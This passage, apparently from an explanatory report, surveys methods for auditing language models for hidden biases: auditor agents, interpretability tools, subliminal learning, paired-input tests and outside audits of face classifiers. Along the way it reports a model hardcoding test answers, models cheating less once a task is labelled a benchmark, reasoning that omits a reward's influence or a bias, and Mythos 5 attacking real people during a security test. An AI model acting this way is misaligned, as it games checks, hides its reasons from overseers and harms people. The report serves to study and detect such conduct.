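A tool can also distract the auditor. Petri had already held many test conversations with each model, and the auditor could read summaries of the 50 most suspicious. With these summaries, the auditor found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it found a bias about animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them. When the auditor used the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it pursued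 ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

In other cases the auditor saw the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test answers without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed directly relevant features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this plainly, but the auditor took it for flattery, much as some data scientists saw the spike at age 38 and explained it away.

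A sparse autoencoder did help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation but only when discussing specific legislation. In the easiest group, the auditor found this bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. Nobody had told the auditor to ask about regulation, but the autoencoder's features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. The auditor found the bias in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 of 16 with two of the questioning tools with a helper.

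User sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, exposed the bias towards Anthropic's researchers. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then compared how it treated people from different AI companies. The auditor rarely found this bias through chat alone, and none of the internal tools helped.

### A preference that passes through unrelated data

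Searching the training data for a bias works only if the data contain signs of it that a reader can recognise. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which the data contain no such signs.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell one language model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They train a second model, the student, on the numbers. The numbers contain no reference to cats, but the student sometimes acquires the teacher's preference. When asked for its favourite animal, it may answer with an enthusiastic pun about cats. Researchers have found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in smaller models from Alibaba and Google.

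A language model chooses each word or number by assigning a probability to every possible continuation. Giving the teacher model a preference for cats shifts all these probabilities slightly, including those for numbers. No single number represents a cat, so the preference appears only as a statistical pattern across the whole dataset. A student model that starts from the same weights as the teacher can learn this pattern in training and acquire the preference.

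Suppose that an ordinary model would continue a certain sequence with 982 in 3.0% of cases, and the cat-loving teacher in 3.1%. At 5% significance and 80% power, the usual formula gives the number of continuations that an auditor would need from each model to detect the difference:

continuations per model ≈ 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.001² ≈ 456,000

Even then, the auditor would learn only that the teacher slightly prefers 982, which reveals nothing about cats. Neither a search for the word "cat" nor a filter for opinions about animals would find anything.

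Developers often train one model on another's output, so a bias could spread this way unintentionally. It is less clear how widely this happens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on to a model's weights instead of changing all of them. If that is right, the danger depends on how developers train the student model as well as on the data's content.

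### Amplifying a faint preference

An auditor can examine a trained model even when nobody can see a preference in its training data. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) studied preferences that a model expresses only when the subject comes up. They planted two in a small Llama model, one for owls and one for the soft drink Fanta. When asked about animals or drinks, the models showed the preference. Across 60 open-ended questions on other subjects, they mentioned owls or Fanta no more often than the original model did.

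An auditor who does not think to ask about animals therefore has little evidence of the bias. But the biased model still assigns slightly different probabilities to words than the original does, even when their outputs look the same. The method, also called Distill to Detect, makes this difference visible.

The auditor takes a copy of the original model and attaches a short prefix of adjustable numbers, which affects the copy's answers much as a hidden instruction would. Training leaves the copy's own weights alone and changes only the prefix, until the copy's probabilities come as close as possible to the suspected model's on 5,000 ordinary requests. For each next word, the quantity to reduce is

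mismatch = Σ p(word) × log( p(word) / q(word) )

where p is the suspected model's probability, q is the copy's, and the sum covers every possible word. The mismatch is zero if the two agree exactly.

The prefix is too small to reproduce everything that changed in the suspected model, so it captures mainly the strongest and most consistent pattern. In the owl model, the eight strongest patterns of change contained 86% of the shift towards owl-related words but only 51% of the overall change.

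Leaving out the other changes can amplify the preference, because some of them may have been masking it. Suppose the preference raises the score for "owl" by 5 points everywhere, while other changes lower it by 4 points on unrelated questions. On those questions, the suspected model and a perfect copy of it would both show a net rise of 1 point. A copy that keeps the whole preference but only a quarter of the other changes would show a rise of 5 − 1 = 4 points.

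Talaei and colleagues then gave the copy to two existing auditors, Petri and the one from *AuditBench*, for 30 sessions each. They also tried copies that used LoRA or retrained all the weights. These are the shares of sessions that identified the preference:

| Preference and auditor | Suspected model | Copy with prefix | Copy with LoRA | Fully retrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls, Petri | 37% | 70% | 10% | 17% |
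| Owls, *AuditBench* | 13% | 30% | 6% | 11% |
| Fanta, Petri | 33% | 100% | 47% | 47% |
| Fanta, *AuditBench* | 17% | 67% | 20% | 40% |

The prefix did better in every row, although the rise from 13% to 30% is only four sessions versus nine and could be chance. The larger copies also learned the preferences, but they had enough capacity to learn when not to show them, so they were about as hard to audit as the suspected model. Prefixes equivalent to 16 words or pieces of words worked better than shorter or longer ones.

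Repeated sessions do not replace the method, because an auditor who doesn't know the answer can't tell which session was right. With a 37% success rate, the chance that at least one of five sessions yields the correct answer, owls, is 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90%, but other sessions may yield preferences that do not exist. Talaei and colleagues therefore reject counting a set of sessions as a success whenever at least one is correct.

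In a Qwen model from Alibaba, the prefix raised Petri's detection rate from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta, so Petri still missed each preference in most sessions. The method still worked after later training on mathematics problems, with Petri identifying the owl preference in 28 of 30 sessions.

The researchers had told Petri to look for preferences of this general kind, because its standard scenarios focus on harmful conduct. They also think the prefix works well partly because it resembles the way they planted the preferences, so biases with another origin may be harder to amplify. The method needs the original model and the suspected model's exact probabilities, which a customer using a chatbot does not have. Liking owls is a simple preference that centres on a few words. Talaei and colleagues have not yet tested the method on political framing or demographic stereotypes,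 which may involve many small changes with no dominant pattern.

### Reading a model's internals in late 2026

Sparse autoencoders are still used, but they produce more features than anyone can easily read. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of the features concern grammar or the choice of a particular word. The researchers tried averaging the activity over a whole message before extracting features. They tested this on a model that gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The usual features were mostly about arithmetic and digits, while the averaged ones included a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge chose the averaged features as the better description of a message 77% of the time. However, the averaged features were less useful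 for identifying which of ten messages they came from, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the usual features.

A newer approach translates the activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction:

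share explained = 1 − (average reconstruction error / average error from always guessing the mean)

The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. A description can score well without being true, and many contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes or recurred over several neighbouring words. The researchers therefore use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which they then confirm by other means, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with heatmaps.

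They tested the method on the model that Marks and colleagues had built. Automated auditors that could read the descriptions found the cause of the model's behaviour more effectively than auditors with other tools. These auditors could succeed without the training data, which had been an important source of evidence for the human teams.

The method also helped explain a bias that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native speaker of that language, often before anything in the message plausibly pointed to it. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. They had already noticed the strange replies, so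 the descriptions helped them find a cause but did not reveal an unsuspected bias.

Descriptions can also mention an influence that the model's answer leaves out. In one test, the user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model always gave an odd number without the code, but almost always gave an even one with it. Its answers never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. When the researchers changed the reward to a penalty in the descriptions, converted them back into activations and inserted these into the model, it gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the descriptions had captured part of the cause.

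In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains how such results have changed the work of Anthropic's interpretability team. For years the team mainly aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into components and describing how these interact, but this has proved difficult. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting problems that do not appear in a model's written reasoning. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitoring deployed models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

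This is urgent partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### When a model treats the situation as a test

All audits that rely on questioning a model assume that it behaves in a test as it would in use. This assumption has become weaker. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents this as one of several signs that oversight is getting harder.

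A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. In its audit, Anthropic used tools that read internal activity to look for cases where the suspicion did change the model's behaviour. It linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a blogger called cheema objects that the company barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

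Another blogger, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured such an effect in a single programming task that invited cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate hardly moved, from 57% to 53%. A tester who watched ten attempts would have these chances of seeing no cheating at all:

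without the line: 0.66¹⁰ ≈ 2%

with the line: 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 48%

Ten honest attempts would therefore be strong evidence against a 34% cheating rate in the first case, but in the second they would reveal little about how the model behaves when nothing identifies the task as a test. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the calculation applies to any behaviour that is rarer in tests.

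It is unclear how far this affects ordinary biases. Developers openly test for cheating and try to train it away, but a slight preference for one kind of loan applicant may not depend on whether the model represents the situation as a test, particularly if nothing in the application suggests one.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during an AISI security test, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

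Testers can also make their tests harder for a model to recognise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test scenarios for Opus 4.6 to be more realistic, and the descriptions of the model's activations then mentioned a test less often. The same measure flagged only two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, and in both the user was designing a test.

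## Paired-input tests: biases that language models do not mention

An auditor who questions a chatbot has to guess which subject will reveal its bias. Finding bias is easier when a language model makes the same kind of decision many times, as it would for a lender or an employer. The auditor can change only one attribute of an application and compare the model's decisions on the two versions. This doesn't require access to the model's weights.

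The method comes from field experiments on hiring. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers CVs under White-sounding or Black-sounding names. Arcuschin and colleagues, who apply the idea to language models, report that the resulting gap in callbacks was 50%. An employer would notice the same CV under two names, so a field experiment can only compare averages. A language model with no memory of earlier conversations can judge both versions of every application.

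A model can also write out its reasons, so a tester can check whether they mention the attribute that changed. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged example questions so that the right answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their written reasoning did not mention the pattern.

### When a change counts as a hidden bias

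Arcuschin and colleagues call a factor an unverbalized bias if it shifts a model's decisions by more than chance would explain and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Suppose a tester writes 1,000 loan applications in both a formal and a casual tone, and a model decides on each version:

| | Approved when casual | Rejected when casual |
|---|---|---|
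| Approved when formal | 450 | 70 |
| Rejected when formal | 30 | 450 |

In 900 cases the tone made no difference. The other 100 decisions flipped, but flips alone prove little, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can change their answer when nobody has changed the question. If tone has no effect, about as many decisions should flip one way as the other. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

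(70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16

Chance would produce a split this uneven about one time in 16,000. A 55–45 split would give a result of 1, which chance produces about a third of the time. The effect size is the difference in approval rates, (70 − 30) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points.

McNemar's test cannot detect a bias that runs in opposite directions in different cases. If a model favoured women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs to the same extent, the flips would cancel out. Arcuschin and colleagues could not have seen such a pattern in hiring, because all their candidates applied for the same software engineering job.

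Testing many attributes produces false alarms, so the researchers use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of attributes tested. With 100 attributes, the threshold for each is 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005. The formal tone in the example would still pass, but weaker biases would not. In one experiment with 281 attributes, Gemma 2 9B's approval rate was 2.2 percentage points higher for women and 1.8 points higher for African Americans. Neither result passed the corrected threshold, although both would have passed in a study that tested only those two attributes. Testing more attributes therefore covers more possible biases but misses more of the weak ones.

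### How another model proposes what to test

OpenAI's model o3 proposes the candidate biases. A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and gives o3 three from each. Without seeing any decisions, o3 lists attributes that might influence them, and for each attribute it suggests one edit that would strengthen it and one that would weaken it. A second model makes these edits to the other applications, and a third discards candidates whose edits change too much else.

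The program first tests each remaining candidate on about 200 applications, then keeps enlarging the sample. It stops early if the evidence is strong or the candidate has almost no chance of passing. This saved about a third of the cost, which came to roughly $5,000 for seven models and three tasks.

The program drops most candidate biases because the model cites them. For loans, it considered 152 candidates for GPT-4.1. It dropped 70 because the model regularly cited them in its ordinary reasoning, and another 59 because the model cited them when its decision flipped. A further 21 had no significant effect, which left two hidden biases.

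The 30% limit is arbitrary, but moving it would change little, because when decisions flipped, models usually cited an attribute either very often or hardly ever. Only 8% of cases fell between 20% and 40%. The model that checks for citations is a bigger source of error. It agreed with human judges on 84 of 100 examples, and its mistakes tended to make the test miss real biases rather than report false ones. When the researchers planted 40 secret biases in one model's instructions, the whole procedure detected 34.

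### What seven models left out

The hiring task used 1,336 CVs, the loan task 2,500 invented applications and the admissions task 1,500 invented students. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3, all well behind the best models of late 2026. These are some of the biases:

| Task and model | Version the model favoured | Effect in points | How often the reasoning cited it |
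|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, QwQ-32B | Fluent in Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 12B | Flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Admissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female | 4.3 | 10.9% |

There were 52 such results, with effects that averaged 3.4 points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0. Some of them overlap, because o3 often proposed several ways to test for the same bias. In hiring, for example, six concerned gender.

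Many of the results matched biases that researchers had already found by hand. Five of the seven models favoured women in hiring, and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names. Every hidden gender or racial bias that the program found, in any task, favoured women or the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

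Earlier manual work on these tasks had not covered the Spanish, English and tone preferences. These preferences are not very surprising, since people also judge each other by how they write, but they show that the program can find biases missing from the usual demographic lists.

Arcuschin and colleagues also report confidence intervals, and 17 of the 52 include zero. This is weak evidence that those 17 findings are due to chance, because the intervals were calculated with a method for two separate groups, which ignores the fact that both versions come from the same application. In the example of formal and casual loan applications, that method would give an effect of 4 points plus or minus about 4.4, while a paired calculation gives 4 plus or minus 1.9.

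### The same facts with a different conclusion

One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but in the approval it judged that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion either time.

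In another pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", suspected fraud and rejected the loan. When the application described him as African American, the model called the income strong and approved the loan.

Neither pair alone proves that religion or ethnicity changed the decision, because the model might have given different answers if run twice on the same application. For religion, the published effect and significance level imply that the decision flipped in roughly 350 cases, about 220 favouring the minority religion and 130 going the other way. If flips unrelated to religion split evenly, religion explains only about 90 of the 220. The single cases illustrate the bias, but the evidence for it is the imbalance across 2,500 applications.

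### Is an effect of three points important?

An effect of three percentage points is a small risk for one applicant, but a model that screened a million applications would decide about 30,000 of them differently. The importance of the effect also depends on the approval rate. A rise from 50% to 53% gives the favoured group 6% more approvals, while a rise from 5% to 8% gives it 60% more.

Legitimate factors can have effects of a similar size to those of biases. When Arcuschin and colleagues removed the random variation from Gemma 3 12B's answers, signs that a candidate was Black raised the acceptance rate by 2.0 to 2.3 percentage points, and a more professional email address raised it by 1.2 to 2.7. An employer might accept the effect of the email address but would have to explain the effect of race, so the size of an effect does not determine whether it is wrong.

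The hidden biases are also small partly because the method excludes those that models mention. In a follow-up test on hiring, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points and living near the job raised it by 20, but the model cited good English in 79% of its reasoning and always cited living nearby. A lender or employer who looked only at the list of hidden biases would miss the largest effects on the model's decisions.

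### Realistic details bring out larger biases

The size of a bias can change with details unrelated to the applicant. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) began with a standard test in which real CVs differed only in names and pronouns, and the models were instructed not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias in this test.

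The researchers then added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its public careers page. Mistral Small 24B's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 points to 11, even with the same instructions against discrimination. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all developed a racial bias of 6 to 9 points when the details were Meta's. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the bias, but it returned when the employer wanted only the top 10% of candidates.

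Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The bias was about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity from the Meta careers page text, though that language had seemed a likely cause. They were testing for racial and gender bias, which developers have worked hardest to remove. If a paragraph about company culture can bring these biases back, a simple test that finds no bias is poor evidence that a model lacks less familiar ones.

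They also tried to remove the bias inside the models. Using a separate set of invented applications, they averaged each model's internal activations for White and for Black applicants. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents race. While the model reads a CV, the intervention replaces its position along that direction with the midpoint between the groups:

new activations = old activations − (position − midpoint) × direction

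If White applicants average 3 along the direction and Black applicants average 1, every CV's value is set to 2. The researchers did the same for gender. This reduced the bias to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 in all of them. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the four models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma 3 models.

The intervention also worked when the CVs contained no racial names and instead listed membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models preferred candidates from the Black colleges, and the intervention removed most of this preference. It used a direction learned from other signs of race, so race is a likelier explanation for the preference than the colleges' prestige or region.

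This method needs access to the model's activations, and somebody has to name the attribute first. It can remove a known bias through its proxies, but it would not reveal that a lender's model treats applications submitted at midnight differently.

### False reasons or incomplete ones

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision flipped with the candidate's race or gender, and found that its reasoning never acknowledged either. They also searched other models' reasoning, by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found no mention of race or gender in conditions where the decisions were clearly biased.

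An explanation that omits a bias can still give true reasons. The applicant in the religion case did have that debt-to-income ratio, and it may have counted in both decisions. A model writes its reasoning before its decision, so religion could have affected how it described the debt, and that description could have led to the rejection. The explanation would then be true but incomplete. If the rejection was already determined and the reasoning was produced to justify it, the explanation would be false. Paired inputs cannot distinguish these possibilities, so a tester would have to edit the reasoning and see whether the decision changed.

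Neither kind of explanation mentions religion, so neither helps someone looking for a bias. But the difference between them would matter to an applicant who wanted to know whether paying off some debt would help.

Some decisions also flipped for reasons unrelated to religion, and in those cases the model was right not to cite it. The citation rate across all flips therefore makes omissions look more common than they are, but when that rate is only 1% or 2%, these cases cannot explain most of the flips in which the model did not cite religion.

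The program looks only for biases that a model does not mention, so finding none does not show that the model is neutral. It found none for Grok 4.1 Fast in admissions, where Grok openly guessed applicants' ethnicity from their names and wrote that being from a minority "adds diversity value". Grok cited one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary reasoning, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In the loan task, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The researchers' definition counts this as mentioning the factor, so the filter would discard the case even if the background did influence the decision and Grok's statement was false.

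Training a model to reason may not solve the problem. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chua and Evans in which reasoning models mentioned the influence of an artificial hint, such as a professor's suggested answer, 59% of the time, compared with 7% for ordinary models. Arcuschin and colleagues then compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with an ordinary model built from the same starting weights, testing both on loan applications. Both models mentioned about 97% of the factors that significantly affected their decisions. Each still had three hidden biases, though not the same ones, and the factors left unmentioned included race and gender.

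### Dialect as a hidden sign of race

Language models can treat people differently by race even when nobody states their race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted an experiment from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects. They gave language models tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in standard American English, then asked about the people who wrote them. One pair was "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

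The tests covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". When it judged people by dialect, its associations were all negative, such as "lazy". On average, the models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of these speakers and 62.1% of the others. When the defendants were guilty of murder, the models sentenced 27.7% of speakers of African American English to death, and 22.8% of the others. These trials were unrealistic, but they show that dialect alone can change a model's answer.

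Training on human feedback corrected the bias that developers knew about and tested for, making GPT-3.5's open statements about African Americans more positive than its predecessor's, but it had no clear effect on the associations with dialect. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the usual training data did not include examples teaching models to treat the two dialects equally.

Newer models still have a dialect bias, although nobody has shown how its size compares with GPT-4's. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they generally rated the standard version more favourably, mostly by a small or moderate amount. When they saw both versions together,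 the gap usually grew, and DeepSeek-V3's average effect rose by about half.

Paired-input tests normally show the model one version at a time, so they may find less bias than an employer would get by asking a model to rank candidates against each other. However, real candidates do not submit the same text in two dialects, and showing a model both may prompt it to look for a difference. Some other versions of Llama also showed smaller effects in side-by-side comparisons than Llama 3.1 8B did.

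In side-by-side comparisons, naming the dialect increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model, although Hofmann and colleagues' results might have suggested that it would make models more careful. Retraining Llama to give both versions the same score reduced the gap for some traits and widened it for others.

Dialect can also affect what information a model gives a user. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared users who said they were Black with users who wrote in African American English. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B refused requests more often when users stated their race, but almost never when users wrote in dialect, and the answers to dialect speakers were also less sanitised. A test that only inserted the words "I'm Black" would have missed the effect of dialect.

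### Swapping names 1.9 billion times

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, applied the method to 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries. They wrote sentences for which the correct answer should be the same whoever is named. One describes a policy plan whose "funding claims collapsed when partners requested verification". A model should label the plan's author not credible, whether that author is Sweden or Algeria. The audit covered 16 models, 12 tasks, three languages and four ways of wording the request, totalling 1.9 billion data points.

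Models gave more favourable labels to left-wing politicians than to right-wing ones, and to Western and richer countries than to the Global South. They also favoured Western companies, but gave less favourable labels to defence and drug companies. Larger models had stronger biases, and post-training to follow instructions reduced them. Writing the requests in Chinese or Russian did not remove the preference for the West.

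The sentences were artificial, so the researchers repeated part of the audit with real news reports, tweets and financial texts. For Llama 3 70B, the bias scores from real text correlated with those from artificial text at 0.88 to 0.98. This is good evidence that artificial sentences produce much the same ranking of names as real ones.

It is harder to tell how many decisions these biases would change. Each score compares a name with all the others for the same sentence:

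bias score = (score for this name − average score for all names) / standard deviation across names

Suppose a model gives one country a 95% chance of being "not credible" and another 97%, with a standard deviation of one point. The two countries are then two standard deviations apart, although the model labels both "not credible". Such a difference may be unimportant even when a very large sample makes it certain.

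The scale does help with discovery. Once every company has a score, researchers can group the companies by industry or region and look for unexpected patterns. But they can only find biases about names, because they changed only the names.

### Edits that change more than one thing

A paired test can isolate a bias only if the edit changes nothing else that could affect the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues' quality check removed 235 of 556 candidate biases (42%) because their edits did not meet this requirement. For example, o3 proposed replacing an applicant's college with a more famous one, but the edited CVs often changed the degree as well. Similarly, edits that made CVs longer also added achievements.

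Some edits that passed have the same weakness. In one pair for the tone test, the casual applicant wanted to "just relax and have some great times" on holiday, while the formal one wanted to take his family. The Spanish edits sometimes added experience of translating documents or bilingual teaching, so QwQ-32B's decisions may have reflected the experience as well as the language. The researchers also tried other languages on four models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, French and German had little effect, and Mandarin clearly raised acceptance in only one model. They conclude that ethnic associations probably play a part. But they tested only 200 CVs per language, and QwQ-32B was not among the four models.

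Similar problems affect the dialect experiments. Haq and Saldías wrote their dialect prompts themselves, and the one in African American English begins with "Yo", so a model could be responding to the informal tone as well as to the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues tested this kind of explanation with other dialects and with text containing random errors, and neither could account for their results.

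Removing faulty edits also creates a gap in the search. To make a candidate look older, o3 suggested adding jobs from 20 years ago, which also made the candidate more experienced. The quality check rightly rejected these edits, so that test of age bias never took place. Anyone who read only the final list could wrongly assume that the test had been run and had found no bias.

### Blind spots in the model that proposes candidates

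A program like this cannot find a bias that o3 does not propose. Language models learn from much of the same text, so o3 may fail to propose the attributes that other models have learned to use without mentioning them. The auditing tool in *Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) also relies on a helper model, which suggests the words to test. Users can edit the suggestions in case that model's biases affect them.

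The instructions may narrow the search further. They direct o3 to consider what might influence "a malicious or biased human", which should lead it to familiar prejudices and make it less likely to propose a preference that no person would have, such as for a certain number of commas. But they also call for incidental details that should not matter. If every loan application carried a time stamp, o3 might well propose the hour, even if the lender's staff had not thought of it.

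None of these experiments measures how many biases o3 misses. The planted biases cannot show this, because the researchers chose them from o3's own list. In five runs on loan applications with Gemma 3 12B, the program found a gender bias every time, biases about English and tone four times, and an ethnic bias twice. A single run can therefore miss a bias that another would find, but repeating the runs would not reveal a bias that o3 never proposes.

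## Audits of systems in use: what outsiders found and what access they needed

Arcuschin and colleagues could run each model as often as they liked on applications they had prepared. An auditor of a system in use has only the access the owner allows, which may be a public web service or totals that the owner's staff have calculated. But the audit can cover the product that people actually encounter.

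### Three programs that classify faces

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a photographed face as male or female. The companies offered these as online services, so the researchers had the same access as any customer, sending in photographs and getting back labels. In their documentation, the companies did not say what training data they had used or report accuracy on any existing test of gender classification.

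A public collection of photographs would have been a poor test, because such collections contained few dark-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, 59.4% were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4%, or 22 people, were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist classified their skin types. These are the programs' error rates:

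| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |

Face++ was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on any other group, even though its overall error rate was 16.5% for darker faces and 4.7% for lighter ones. Comparing skin types alone would have wrongly suggested a general problem with dark skin.

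The overall figure also depends on who is in the test. If Microsoft's program had the same error rates on a group with the make-up of IJB-A, its overall error rate would be

0.594 × 0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.044 × 20.8% ≈ 2.2%

Its accuracy would rise from 93.7% to 97.8% without the program getting better for anybody.

The Nordic portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately, where picture quality was consistent and members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Picture quality therefore cannot fully explain the gap. They caution that skin colour may not explain the gap either, since skin colour may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data. *Understanding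 Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites a later analysis which concluded that skin type itself had a minimal effect, and describes the causes as still poorly understood.

The companies improved their programs anyway. Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up study, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), judged companies by whether they had narrowed the gaps between combined groups such as darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, according to *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits. It found that all three companies had released new versions, and that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women. The retest used the same portraits, which the companies knew about by then, so it may overstate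 the improvement on other photographs.

### A health-care score that predicted the wrong thing

Buolamwini and Gebru could rely on their labels because they tested the programs on public figures whose sex they could look up. In health care, the right answer can be much harder to define. Hospitals in the United States use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used score, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

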